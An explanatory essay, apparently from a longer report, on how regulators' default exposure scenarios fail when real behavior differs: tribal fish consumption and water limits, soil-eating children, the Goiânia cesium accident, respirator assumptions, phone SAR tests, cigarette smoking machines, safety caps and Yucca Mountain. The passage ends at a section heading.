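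Courts have reached different results when reviewing EPA's decisions on chemicals. In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld EPA's decision to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under the Superfund law. Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, read the opinion as an unqualified affirmation of that authority. About three weeks later, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. According to Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, the court found EPA's risk analysis arbitrary and held that the agency can't dismiss information in its records without a robust justification. That case arose under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which sets a stricter standard of evidence than ordinary administrative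 law.

The 2025 order also requires federal employees to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. For a Superfund default, that means saying roughly what share of people exceed it. To do that, EPA would first have to find out how those people live, as it conceded in 2004.

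## Which people are exposed to more than the defaults allow?

When EPA calculated how much of a toxic chemical a river could safely contain, it assumed that people ate 6.5 grams of fish a day, or about one 7-ounce meal a month. The Umatilla, Nez Perce, Yakama and Warm Springs tribes of the Pacific Northwest have treaty rights from the 1850s to fish the Columbia River and its tributaries, and they doubted that their members ate so little. In 1990, while EPA was investigating the risks of dioxin and other pollutants in fish, the four tribes set out to learn how far their members exceeded this default.

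### The Columbia River survey

The tribes surveyed their members through the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission (CRITFC), which they had created in 1977, with some of the funding from EPA. CRITFC's *A Fish Consumption Survey* (1994) describes the method. The tribes drew a random sample of 744 adults from the patient lists of reservation health centers, and 513 (69 percent) agreed to be interviewed. The interviewers were tribal members, and each questioned only people from their own tribe. They asked how many fish meals a person ate each week and used foam models of 4-, 8- and 12-ounce fillets to help people judge serving sizes. Two 8-ounce meals a week, for example, come to about 65 grams a day.

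The average was 58.7 grams a day, nine times EPA's figure, even though it includes the 7 percent who ate no fish. The 95th percentile was about 170 grams and the 99th was 389.

The comparison with 6.5 grams is a little unfair to EPA, whose figure left out ocean fish. The national survey behind it put average consumption of fish from all sources at 14.3 grams a day. CRITFC also counted fish from all sources, and by its count the tribes ate about four times as much. But they got roughly 88 percent of their fish from their own and their relatives' catches, friends, ceremonies and tribal distributions, so most of it came from the Columbia system. Much of it was salmon, which spend part of their lives at sea and may pick up some of their contamination there.

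Several of CRITFC's choices lowered the estimate. When people gave a range, it recorded the low end, even if that was zero. It discarded the answers of four adults who reported an implausible number of meals. It also held the interviews in November, when tribal members eat relatively little fish and might underestimate their yearly average. However, people who don't eat fish may have seen little point in turning up, which would have raised the estimate.

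The answers also provide a rough check on people's memories. People reported an average of 1.71 fish meals a week, or fish on about 24 percent of days if each meal was on a separate day. In December and January, when they ate the least, the reported rate was equivalent to 12 percent of days. When interviewers asked about the previous 24 hours, 19 percent said they had eaten fish, which is about what one would expect in late autumn if the recalled frequencies were right.

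Consultants for the Northwest Pulp and Paper Association had earlier estimated fish consumption in the same four tribes without interviews. They divided the fish that the tribes caught and kept by the number of tribal members, which gave 5.6 grams per person a day for 1982 and 16.4 for 1988. CRITFC's average is about three times the higher figure, even after subtracting the 12 percent of fish that came from shops and other outside sources. The years differ, and the species counted may too, but a gap this large suggests that the catch records missed much of what people ate.

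### From 6.5 grams to 175

The 6.5 grams came from diaries of food purchases that Americans kept in 1973 and 1974. It was an average over the whole population, so it was not meant to be high. In 2000, EPA switched to the 90th percentile and raised the default to 17.5 grams, or about three 6-ounce meals a month. According to EPA (2014), the new figure came from a national food survey of 1994 to 1996 and covered all Americans, including those who ate no fish.

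The new default was more cautious than the old one but no better at detecting high fish consumption among the tribes. The four tribes' populations on the sampling lists ranged from 818 to 3,872. If all of these people had eaten half a kilogram of fish a day, the national 90th percentile would not have changed. EPA (2018) has since redone the national analysis with survey data from 2003 to 2010 and better statistical methods, but a more accurate national percentile still can't show high consumption in such small groups.

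EPA recommended its default of 17.5 grams only when local or regional data were unavailable. EPA (2015), a summary of the agency's exposure handbook, gave no recommended value for Native American fishers because the existing studies covered limited areas and could not represent these groups as a whole. Even after someone had collected local data, it was difficult to get states to use them.

That can take a long time, as it did in Oregon. According to EPA's *Technical Support Document* (2011) on the state's rules, Oregon adopted limits based on 17.5 grams in 2004, ten years after CRITFC published its survey. Members of the public had warned that the figure might not fit Oregonians, so the state commission asked its staff to look for money for another study. The Umatilla and other tribes then objected to EPA that the limits did not protect their members.

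In October 2008, the state's environmental agency, the Umatilla tribes and EPA jointly recommended 175 grams, according to Oregon DEQ's *Rule adoption* (2011). EPA formally disapproved the old limits in June 2010, according to Oregon DEQ's *Human Health Criteria Issue Paper* (2011). Oregon adopted new limits a year later, and EPA approved them in October 2011, almost 20 years after the interviews. The new limits covered 104 pollutants, by EPA's count.

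The new figure, equivalent to 23 eight-ounce meals a month, is close to the 95th percentile in CRITFC's survey. Oregon still used a fixed high percentile, but based it on the people most exposed instead of the whole country.

### What the fish figure does to a limit

For effects other than cancer, a water-quality limit comes from an equation much like the one for Superfund, solved for the concentration:

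$$C = \frac{RfD \times RSC \times BW}{DI + FCR \times BAF}$$

C is the permitted concentration in milligrams per liter. RfD is the reference dose and BW is body weight. RSC is the share of the reference dose that may come from fish and water, with the rest left for other sources. DI is the water a person drinks, in liters a day, and FCR is the fish they eat, in kilograms a day. BAF, the bioaccumulation factor, is the concentration in fish divided by the concentration in the water.

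Suppose a state limits a chemical in water to protect someone who eats 17.5 grams of fish and drinks 2 liters of water a day. A person of the same weight who eats 175 grams of fish would take in more than the acceptable amount, by a margin that depends on how much the chemical builds up in fish. If fish concentrate it tenfold, most of the intake comes from drinking water, and the person who eats more fish receives 1.7 times the acceptable amount. If fish concentrate it 1,000-fold, that person receives 9.1 times the acceptable amount, and at 100,000-fold, almost 10 times. Underestimating how much fish people eat therefore leads to the largest excess for chemicals that build up in fish, such as industrial compounds called PCBs.

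For a chemical of this kind, the table gives the intake of adults in CRITFC's survey as a multiple of the acceptable amount. The calculation assumes average body weight, water at exactly the permitted concentration, and fish only from that water.

| Tribal adult | Fish (grams per day) | Limit based on 6.5 grams | Limit based on 17.5 grams | Limit based on 175 grams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
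| Average | 58.7 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 95th percentile | About 170 | 26 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 99th percentile | 389 | 60 | 22 | 2.2 |

Under the limit that Oregon adopted in 2004, the average tribal member would have exceeded the acceptable intake more than threefold. The national default was therefore a problem for ordinary tribal members, not only for the few who ate the most. Even the 175-gram limit leaves out nearly 5 percent of tribal adults, much as a national 95th percentile leaves out 5 percent of the whole population.

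Young children are more exposed than the table suggests because they weigh less. Those in the survey who ate fish averaged 19.6 grams a day. For a 15-kilogram child, that is 1.3 grams per kilogram of body weight, about five times the 0.25 grams per kilogram that the 17.5-gram default assumes for a 70-kilogram adult.

These multiples do not show that anyone was poisoned. Where the equation assigns a fifth of the reference dose to fish and water, ten times the allowed intake is twice the reference dose. Real fish may also contain more or less of a contaminant than the limits permit. CRITFC stressed that its survey was not a health risk assessment, which would also require measuring contaminants in the fish. EPA then paid for those measurements. Researchers found 92 contaminants, including PCBs, in fish sampled from tribal fishing waters between 1996 and 1998, according to EPA's *Columbia River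 Fish Contaminant Survey*.

For carcinogens, a state can also offset a higher fish consumption figure by accepting a higher risk. If a chemical builds up strongly in fish, a limit that holds the cancer risk to one in a million for a person eating 17.5 grams leaves a person eating 175 grams with a risk of one in 100,000. A state that adopts the 175-gram figure but relaxes its target risk to one in 100,000 therefore ends up with the same limit. Congressional Research Service (2016) found that states and EPA were arguing over both the consumption figure and the target risk. EPA was encouraging a target of one in a million for highly exposed groups as well as for the general population.

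A state that uses a national figure for fish consumption accepts a higher risk for the tribes, one in 100,000, without having to say so. Someone might reasonably defend that risk for a small group. The survey revealed this consequence of the default, so people could argue about it.

### When people eat less than they would like

A survey records how much people eat from a river now, which may be less than they would eat if the river were clean. This suppression effect can make a limit too weak even when it is based on good data.

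Suppose people would eat 100 grams of fish a day from a clean river, but pollution warnings have persuaded them to eat only 25. A survey correctly finds 25 grams. For a chemical that builds up in fish, a limit based on that figure is four times as high as it would be at 100 grams, because the existing pollution has reduced how much fish people eat. If the river stays at that limit, people who go back to eating 100 grams will take in four times the acceptable amount, so the warnings have to stay.

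Scarcity can suppress consumption too, and on the Columbia it seems to have mattered more than fear of contamination. About 70 percent of respondents aged 30 and over told CRITFC that they or their families ate a different amount of fish than 20 years earlier. Of these, 68.5 percent ate less, by an average of 2.8 meals a week, and 26 percent ate more, by an average of 2.4. Most of those who ate less gave reasons such as fewer fish, shorter fishing seasons or smaller tribal distributions. Others mentioned changes in taste, family size or access to fish. Contamination doesn't appear in CRITFC's summary of their answers.

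Catch records support the explanation. The tribes' harvest of sockeye salmon fell from 120,000 fish in 1960 to 2,400 in 1990.

The older respondents ate on average about 0.9 fewer fish meals a week than they had two decades earlier, counting both increases and decreases. All adults in the survey averaged 1.7 fish meals a week. People may therefore have eaten about 50% more fish in the earlier period, and a limit based on that diet would be about a third lower. This estimate is rough because some answers described individuals and others described whole families.

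Cleaner water alone would not bring back fish that had disappeared for other reasons, but a limit also has to hold in the future, and CRITFC expected its members to eat more fish if the runs recovered. That seems to have happened in Idaho. In surveys with five tribes there, two of which EPA (2016) and EPA (2016) describe in detail, tribal members generally ate more fish than the 1994 study had found. EPA reports that they attributed this partly to improved habitat and more available fish.

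Suppression complicates the usual preference for behavioral data over defaults. Even an accurate survey can be the wrong basis for a limit if the hazard, or other damage to the river, has already changed what people do. The Idaho surveys also documented heritage rates, meaning what people ate historically. These are harder to verify than current diets, and regulators who rely on them have to decide how much of a past way of life a limit should allow for, which more careful measurement can't settle.

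### Where the US rules stand

EPA's *Water Quality Standards Regulatory Revisions To Protect Tribal Reserved Rights* (2024) required states to consider tribes' rights to fish, hunt and gather outside their reservations when setting water-quality standards. In a fact sheet, EPA (2024) told states to consider the "unsuppressed" future exercise of those rights, so low current consumption would no longer be enough to determine the standards.

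Twelve states sued, and in September 2025 EPA told the court that it would no longer defend the rule because it had concluded that the Clean Water Act gave it no authority to impose such a requirement (EPA, *Revising the Federal Water Quality Standards Regulation to Protect Tribal Reserved Rights*). As of March 2026, the judge had kept the case on hold while EPA worked on a repeal (Hanson, 2026, *EPA Looks To Rescind Biden Era Rule On Tribal Water Rights*). In April, the National Tribal Water Council asked EPA whether anything the tribes said during consultation could still change the outcome (NTWC, 2026). By August, EPA was close to proposing the repeal (Willson, 2026, *EPA moves to rescind Biden-era tribal water quality rule*).

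The repeal alone would not change limits that already use tribal data, which vary by state. From 1992, Washington's limits were based on 6.5 grams. EPA later changed them three times, although the 1994 survey findings stayed the same. It replaced them in 2016 with limits based on 175 grams, withdrew those in 2020 and restored them in November 2022, according to EPA's *Federal Human Health Criteria for Washington State Waters*. A state business association sued in 2023, and Puget Sound Institute has since reported a court order that may end the dispute.

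In December 2022, Florida was still using limits based on eating 6.5 grams of fish a day, a figure that EPA (2022) noted was never derived from Florida data. For a carcinogen that builds up in fish, a limit based on 6.5 grams a day is about 27 times as high as one based on 175 grams at the same target risk.

### Children who eat soil

The tribes were easy to find once someone decided to look, because they had membership lists, reservations and a commission of their own. Interviewers needed only three weeks to establish how much fish people ate. Investigators could also identify the laverbread eaters of South Wales and bottle-fed infants in advance. Children who swallow a lot of soil are harder to identify, because they may live next door to children who swallow very little.

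By some estimates, EPA's default of 200 milligrams of soil a day is too low for about a third of young children, and it was never meant to cover children with pica, who eat soil deliberately.

Children who deliberately eat soil can swallow far more than the default of 200 milligrams a day. A teaspoon of dry soil weighs roughly 5 grams, as much as the default allows in 25 days. If the soil contains 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram, a 15-kilogram child who eats a teaspoon takes in about 0.033 milligrams of the chemical per kilogram of body weight at once, compared with 0.0013 on a default day. A child who does this once a week, on top of the usual 200 milligrams a day, averages more than 900 milligrams of soil a day, between four and five times the default.

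That average may be a fair measure of the danger from a chemical that does harm slowly. If a chemical can poison a child in a single dose, though, the teaspoon matters more than the average, and a default based on long-term intake does not cover it. Raising the default to 5 grams a day would cover a child who eats a teaspoon of soil in a day, but it would also make the permitted concentration 25 times lower in every yard for a chemical whose limit depends on swallowed soil. To protect only the few children who eat this much, officials have to find them by asking parents or testing the children.

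## When does behavior fall outside the scenario altogether?

Behavior falls outside the scenario when the exposure equation doesn't include it. A regulator who learns that people eat ten times as much fish as the default can put the new figure into the same equation, because the equation already includes fish consumption. But sometimes people are exposed to a hazard by a route that no assessor listed, or ignore rules that the assessor expected them to follow. In other cases, the product itself changes how people behave.

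### The radiotherapy source in Goiânia

Around the end of 1985, a private clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises and left behind a radiotherapy machine. *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the International Atomic Energy Agency's review, describes the machine's source as 93 grams of cesium chloride, a soluble salt, sealed in steel capsules. An ordinary assessment of such a machine covers radiation that reaches patients, staff and people on the other side of the wall. The assessor assumes that nobody swallows the cesium, because it is sealed, so using a more cautious eating rate still gives an intake of zero.

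In September 1987, two men heard that the derelict clinic contained valuable equipment. They removed the part of the machine that held the source and took it home in a wheelbarrow. One of them pierced the capsule with a screwdriver, scooped out some of the powder and tried to light it, thinking it might be gunpowder. On September 18 he sold the pieces to a junkyard. That night the junkyard's manager saw the capsule glowing blue. He thought the powder might be valuable or even supernatural and brought it into his house.

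Over the next three days, neighbors and relatives came to see it. The manager and a friend gave away fragments the size of rice grains, and several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The manager's brother put some on the table, and his six-year-old daughter handled it while she ate.

Several people fell ill, and doctors at first diagnosed food allergies and tropical diseases, but the manager's wife suspected the powder. On September 28, she and an employee took what was left of the source by bus to the city's health department, where she told a doctor that it was "killing her family". A physicist who happened to be visiting the city measured the radiation the next morning. He arrived in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

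Four people died: the girl, with an estimated dose of 6.0 grays, the manager's wife, with 5.7, and two junkyard employees, with 4.5 and 5.3. The manager survived an estimated 7.0 grays, possibly because he spent more time out of the house, which split his dose into separate exposures. The agency counted 28 people with radiation burns, which may include the four who died. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated.

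The girl took in an estimated 1 billion becquerels, 250 times the annual limit for a radiation worker. At the strength of this source, that is less than 2 milligrams of powder. EPA's default assumes that young children swallow 200 milligrams of soil a day, over 100 times as much, so the amount was more than cautious enough. But the scenario left out the possibility that cesium chloride would be on the dinner table.

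An assessor could have foreseen that a radiation source might end up in the wrong hands, since the IAEA lists similar earlier accidents in Mexico City, Algeria, Morocco and Ciudad Juárez. It was harder to predict what people would do with this one. The IAEA thought that without the glow and the powder's solubility, the accident might have resembled the one in Ciudad Juárez in 1983, which caused little contamination and no deaths. Scientists were still studying the cause of the glow in 1988. Even someone who predicted the glow from physics would still have had to guess that people would find it beautiful and share the powder.

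The clinic's license required it to tell Brazil's nuclear authority about any significant change to the equipment or premises, but the clinic did not do so. The authority's control over the source depended on the clinic following that rule.

### Assuming that workers wear their masks

US regulators have faced the same problem with protective equipment. After Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, EPA had to decide whether each of ten priority chemicals posed an unreasonable risk to workers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, EPA used its professional judgment and available information to make assumptions about what protection workplaces had and whether people used it.

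According to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on TSCA Chemical Evaluation* (2025), from a group of former EPA staff, EPA estimated workers' inhalation risks both without a respirator and with one that had a protection factor of 10 or 50. A factor of 50 means that the wearer breathes in a fiftieth of the concentration in the room. EPA also estimated the risks from skin contact with and without gloves. In the protected cases, it assumed that workers always used the equipment and that the equipment performed as rated. The dispute is about which case should determine whether a risk is unreasonable.

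The word "always" matters a great deal. If a worker wears a respirator with protection factor P for a fraction f of the exposure, the protection over the whole period is:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/P}$$

| Share of exposure time with the respirator on | Protection with a factor of 10 | Protection with a factor of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 | 50 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

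A worker who takes off the better respirator for a tenth of the time inhales almost six times as much as in EPA's protected case. Even a perfect respirator would cut exposure only tenfold if worn 90% of the time. An assessor could add a safety margin to the protected case, but the margin would have to be a factor of 50 to cover a worker who wears no respirator, which is the same as leaving the respirator out of the calculation.

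There is little evidence on how much workers actually use their respirators. Doney and colleagues (2005) analyzed a national survey of US workplaces that required respirators. About nine in ten showed at least one sign of an inadequate protection program, and more than half showed five or more. This is a reason to doubt perfect compliance, but the survey covered employers' programs, not the share of time that workers keep their respirators on, which the calculation needs.

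In 2021, EPA stopped assuming that workers always use protective equipment, and it formalized the change in 2024 with the rule *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). The agency acknowledged that many employers do protect their staff, according to AIHA's *Final Rule Outlines Changes to EPA's Risk Evaluation Process* (2024). In September 2025, under a new administration, EPA proposed to reverse the rule. Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026* reports that the agency would again be able to assume, in most circumstances, that workers use compliant equipment.

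The Environmental Protection Network objected that the proposal dropped the requirement to calculate a case without protective equipment. UCSF PRHE (2025), a university program on reproductive health and the environment, wanted EPA to go further than the 2024 rule and ban any consideration of protective equipment in these evaluations. By contrast, the SBA Office of Advocacy argued in its *Comment Letter TSCA Risk Evaluation Rule* (2025) that the 2024 rule had burdened small businesses unnecessarily. The choice is urgent because a court has ordered EPA to complete ten final evaluations by December 31, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

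If nearly every employer supplies good respirators, a calculation that assumes workers have none describes very few workers, and EPA may restrict a chemical that employers already handle safely. If many employers don't supply them, a calculation that assumes respirators doesn't describe those workplaces. Calculating both cases shows how much difference respirators make, but only observation can show how many workers are in each.

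### Phones tested away from the body

Mobile phones emit radio waves, which at high power can heat tissue. Regulators limit the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power that each kilogram of tissue absorbs. The US limit is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue. A laboratory tests a phone by running it at full power next to a head-shaped or torso-shaped mold filled with fluid that imitates tissue.

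The result depends on the gap between the phone and the mold. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Exposure and Testing Requirements for Mobile Phones Should Be Reassessed* (2012) found that manufacturers chose the distance for body tests, up to 2.5 centimeters, based on how they had designed the phone to be used. This made sense for a phone in a belt holster, but people also put phones in their pockets and talk through an earpiece, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not require a test for that. GAO advised the FCC to reassess both the limit and the tests, but later closed both recommendations as not implemented because, after many years, the FCC still had no specific plans to act on them.

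French measurements show how much the gap between phone and body can matter. Until 2016, manufacturers in Europe could choose any test distance up to 25 millimeters, and most phones met the European limit of 2 watts per kilogram at 15 millimeters, according to *Exposure to mobile telephones carried close to the body* (2019), by France's health and safety agency, ANSES. Between 2012 and 2016, the French radio-frequency agency, ANFR, had nearly 300 phones tested at 5 millimeters or in contact with the torso. Many exceeded the limit, and some exceeded 7 watts per kilogram in contact. Europe then cut the maximum test distance to 5 millimeters. In a later batch, ANFR (2018) reported torso values of 0.8 to 2 watts per kilogram, with an average of 1.3.

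Exceeding a test limit does not by itself show that a phone has injured anyone. Laboratories test phones at full power, which phones rarely use for long. Experts told GAO that the limits are a fiftieth of the exposure likely to cause harmful heating, and GAO found that research had not shown that phone use harms people. ANSES found limited evidence, all from animals and cell cultures, that exposure above 2 watts per kilogram affects brain activity. It could not reach a conclusion about other effects.

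The FCC used this margin to defend its test distance, arguing that even if a phone exceeded the limit in normal use, the exposure would still be well below a dangerous level. The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, found this defense inadequate because the FCC hadn't properly explained why it dismissed evidence that exposure below the limit could have health effects other than cancer. The court accepted the FCC's explanation on cancer and did not rule that phones cause harm. But its reasoning exposes a weakness in relying on a large margin, since an agency can't count on all of the margin to cover an unrealistic test if the margin is also there to cover uncertainty about biology.

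The matter is still open in the United States. In April 2026, a campaign group asked the FCC to comply with the court's order (Dreid, 2026). In September, the federal health department asked the public and experts for evidence on wireless radiation (HHS, 2026).

### The iPhone 12

In France's best-known action, ANFR ordered Apple in September 2023 to stop selling the iPhone 12, a phone that adjusts its power to what it senses. ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12* (2023) reports 5.74 watts per kilogram with the phone touching a simulated limb, as when someone holds it or carries it in a trouser pocket. The limit for limbs is 4 watts per kilogram. The phone passed the torso test at a distance of 5 millimeters.

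Apple blamed the test because a phone clamped in a laboratory doesn't move. The iPhone 12 lowers its power when it detects movement, which it treats as a sign that someone is holding or carrying it, so a clamped phone may transmit as if it were lying on a table. Europalov's *Radiodirektivet 2014* (2025), which reprints the European Commission's decision on the case, reports that Apple first proposed leaving a 1-millimeter gap and attaching a motor to shake the phone. ANFR refused, partly because it considered the motor artificial. They then agreed on the test that gave 5.74, in which the phone was measured with no gap and its volume button was pressed every 20 seconds to trigger the detector.

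Apple argued that the laboratory had positioned the phone so that nobody could press the button properly. Ireland's regulator also objected to the French order, but it relied on Apple's documents and did no tests of its own. In August 2025, the Commission sided with France. It found that Apple had not backed up its complaint, and said that testers should use the worst case when the standard allows a range of distances.

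By then Apple had released an update that kept French phones permanently in the lower-power state, and ANFR had lifted the sales ban in December 2023. After the Commission's decision, Apple extended the update to the whole EU. Apple's *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing* still calls the phone safe and the French test inconsistent with international standards. With the update, the phone's compliance no longer depends on how well it detects a human body.

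There is no evidence that Apple designed the detector to pass tests, and saving power near the body is a sensible aim. But a laboratory can no longer measure such a phone without deciding how a person would move it.

### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

Cigarette smokers adjusted their smoking behavior. In 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a standard method for measuring tar and nicotine. A machine took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. The method was meant to let people compare brands, and the FTC said at the time that it did not measure what any human smoker inhaled.

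Cigarette manufacturers found several ways to lower the tar readings from smoking machines, including tiny holes in the filter that let in air. If half of each 35-milliliter puff comes through the holes, the machine draws only 17.5 milliliters through the burning tobacco. The average tar reading of American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell from about 37 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s.

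But smokers seek nicotine, and they can get more of it from the same cigarette by taking bigger puffs, puffing more often, or covering the holes with their lips or fingers, which the machine never does. Kozlowski and colleagues (1980) found that blocking the holes increased the yield of toxic products by 59 to 293 percent.

In *Doses of Nicotine and Lung Carcinogens Delivered to Cigarette Smokers* (2000), Djordjevic, Stellman and Zang recorded how 133 people smoked their usual brands, then programmed a machine to smoke the same way.

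| | Standard machine | Smokers of low-yield brands | Smokers of medium-yield brands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puff volume (milliliters) | 35 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| Seconds between puffs | 60 | 21.3 | 18.5 |
| Tar, compared with the official reading | 1 | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |

Multiplying all the official readings by the same number would not have corrected them. A brand rated at 12 milligrams of tar would still appear to deliver twice as much as one rated at 6 if the machine took bigger puffs and both readings doubled. With the multiples in the table, smokers would get about 23 milligrams from the 12-milligram brand and 16 from the 6-milligram brand, or only about 1.5 times as much.

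In 2001, the National Cancer Institute concluded in *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine* that people who switched to lower-yield brands on their own appeared to make up all the lost nicotine by smoking more intensively. It found no sign that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. It judged that low-yield cigarettes were designed to allow this compensation, and that the official machine readings gave smokers no meaningful information about how much tar and nicotine they would get, even for comparing brands. Many smokers had switched because they believed these cigarettes were less harmful or a step toward quitting.

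Djordjevic's results suggest that compensation is not always complete, since smokers of medium-yield brands still took in more than smokers of low-yield ones. Earlier studies had also found somewhat lower lung cancer rates among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar cigarettes. But Harris and colleagues (2004), who followed more than 900,000 American adults, found no difference in lung cancer deaths among smokers of medium-, low- and very-low-tar filter brands. Only smokers of high-tar unfiltered cigarettes had a greater risk. The machine's ranking was therefore not useful for predicting lung cancer risk over the range from which most smokers were choosing.

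Barclay cigarettes had grooves in the filter that carried air to the smoker's mouth. The test machine's holder left the grooves open, but smokers' lips tended to squash them shut. Barclay's maker, Brown & Williamson, advertised the brand as having 1 milligram of tar. In 1983, the FTC concluded that the test had understated Barclay's tar and that the true rating would be between 3 and 7 milligrams.

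Canada introduced a harsher smoking-machine test, with a 55-milliliter puff every 30 seconds and all the filter's ventilation holes taped over. Taping the holes stops manufacturers from using them to lower their readings, but the machine still smokes every brand the same way. The FTC withdrew its support for the old method in 2008.

### Safety caps and careless storage

People may also respond to a safety feature by taking less care. In 1972, US regulators began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the caps had not produced the expected fall in aspirin poisonings. He suggested that parents who trusted the caps stored medicines less carefully, and that people who found the caps a nuisance left them off. He also thought this carelessness extended to medicines without safety caps, and estimated that it led to about 3,500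 extra poisonings of young children a year from painkillers.

If a closed cap stops nine out of ten children who find the bottle, an assessor who assumes every cap is closed predicts a 90 percent reduction in poisonings. If a quarter of bottles are left open, the reduction is about 68 percent. The benefit would disappear completely only if parents also let children reach medicines about three times as often as before.

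Critics doubt that the effect was so large. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, compared child deaths from swallowed medicines with the number predicted by earlier trends. In a 1996 study of prescription drugs, he found that child-resistant packaging had reduced the death rate by about 45 percent, or roughly 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992. In 2002, he estimated a 34 percent reduction for aspirin. Rodgers worked for the agency that enforced the rule, but death records are a more reliable measure than reports of poisonings, many of which are mild. Viscusi's estimate for other painkillers is also hard to separate from the effect of acetaminophen sales, which grew rapidly in the same years.

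The two accounts are partly compatible, since caps can save lives even if some parents become less careful. The Commission accepted part of Viscusi's mechanism. In 1995, it replaced the 18-to-45-year-olds who tested whether adults could open a package with people aged 50 to 70, because caps that older people can't manage tend to be left off.

### Why a larger default does not help

In each of these cases, how people use the product depends on its design. Write c for the exposure that a design gives in standard use, and h for how intensively people really use it. The assessor doesn't know h and puts a fixed default, h₀, in its place. For two designs, the comparison comes out as:

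$$\text{Calculated: } \frac{c_1 h_0}{c_2 h_0} = \frac{c_1}{c_2} \qquad\qquad \text{Real: } \frac{c_1 h_1}{c_2 h_2}$$

The default cancels out of the comparison, so making it more cautious can't correct the result. If smokers adjust until they get the same amount of nicotine, and tar rises and falls with nicotine, halving c doubles h, so the calculated exposure falls by half while the real exposure stays the same.

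A very high default could still work as an upper bound for a single product if nobody could use any version of it more intensively than the default assumes. That is true of a small object a child might swallow, but few habits have such a limit. For cigarettes, the bound would be so high that every brand would fail, and it would not help in choosing among them.

Behavioral data are also less useful here than in the other cases. One survey was enough to show how much fish the Columbia River tribes ate, and an inspector could find out how many workers at a plant wear their respirators. But a survey of people smoking last year's cigarettes doesn't show how they will smoke next year's if the new filter changes how they puff. The assessor needs to know how h changes with the design, and has to find out again whenever a manufacturer introduces a new feature.

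Competition makes the error worse. A company that tries a hundred filters and sells the one with the lowest reading will tend to pick one that does better on the machine than in a smoker's mouth, even if nobody at the company intends to cheat, so the readings become least reliable for the products that score best. The same would be true of an AI that searched for designs that score well under a fixed default scenario.

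## What have regulators done when behavior could not be predicted?

Officials judging a nuclear waste repository cannot survey the people it might harm, because most of them will not be born for thousands of years. The US government faced this problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which Congress chose in 1987 as the only candidate site for burying spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste. The government has never built the repository, but the safety rules it wrote for the site are the closest precedent for judging a hazard without knowing how exposed people will live.

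In 1992 Congress told EPA to base those rules on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. A 15-member committee chaired by Robert Fri gave its advice in August 1995.

### What the committee thought science could predict

The plan was to place metal canisters of waste in dry volcanic rock, several hundred meters above the water table. The canisters would eventually corrode, and water trickling down from the surface would carry radioactive material into the groundwater. A chapter of the National Academies' report *Protecting Human Health* estimated that the material might take 10,000 to 100,000 years to reach the groundwater, which would then carry it away from the mountain. No river flows nearby, so people would most likely encounter the contamination through wells. Some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years.

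The committee believed scientists could model most of this within reasonable limits. According to another chapter, the National Academies' *Assessing Compliance*, the site's geology should stay stable for about a million years. Past ice ages, earthquakes and eruptions left traces in the rock that geologists can use to put bounds on future ones. Even where the data were poor, as with water seeping through fractures, the committee expected modelers could at least calculate a cautious limit.

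The Yucca Mountain committee found "no scientific basis for predicting human behavior". In about a century, most Americans had stopped farming and growing their own food, and engineers had developed equipment to pump groundwater from the depths found at Yucca Mountain. The committee thought people could extrapolate human activity with reasonable confidence for decades or, at most, a few hundred years. Future people might live elsewhere, leave the groundwater alone, or test and treat their well water, in which case the repository would probably do them little harm. They might also drill into the contaminated plume, drink the water and irrigate their crops with it. The committee saw no sound way to estimate how likely any of this was.

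Even a standard about rock and metal alone, such as a cap on how much material may escape, can depend on assumptions about people. EPA already had caps like that for other repositories, and it had apparently derived them from assumed doses to large populations.

### Why the regulator should choose

The committee therefore advised the government to set default scenarios as a matter of policy. It admitted that any particular scenario would probably be arbitrary. Once a scenario was set, though, the rest of the calculation would be about as uncertain as the geology and engineering behind it.

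It also advised EPA to write the scenario itself rather than leave it to the Department of Energy, which would be applying for the license. People would suspect an applicant of picking the scenario that gave the answer it wanted. They might accept a scenario as a fair test if the regulator chose it openly after hearing from everyone with an interest, so the committee strongly recommended a public rulemaking. It also preferred that EPA set the risk limit without knowing what the scenario would assume, so that one choice would not influence the other.

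The committee wanted the rules to specify one scenario, or at most a few. If they listed dozens, the regulator and the applicant would seem to claim that they had covered every reasonable future, a claim nobody could defend. Some people argued that testing many scenarios would lead to a cheaper and better design. The committee granted that it might, but said the regulator would still have to compare the result with a single level of protection.

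These are good reasons to trust the process, but they don't make the scenario more accurate. A regulator can also prefer a particular outcome. The advantage of public rulemaking is that the regulator has to state the assumptions and answer objections before anyone knows what dose the applicant will calculate.

### The subsistence farmer

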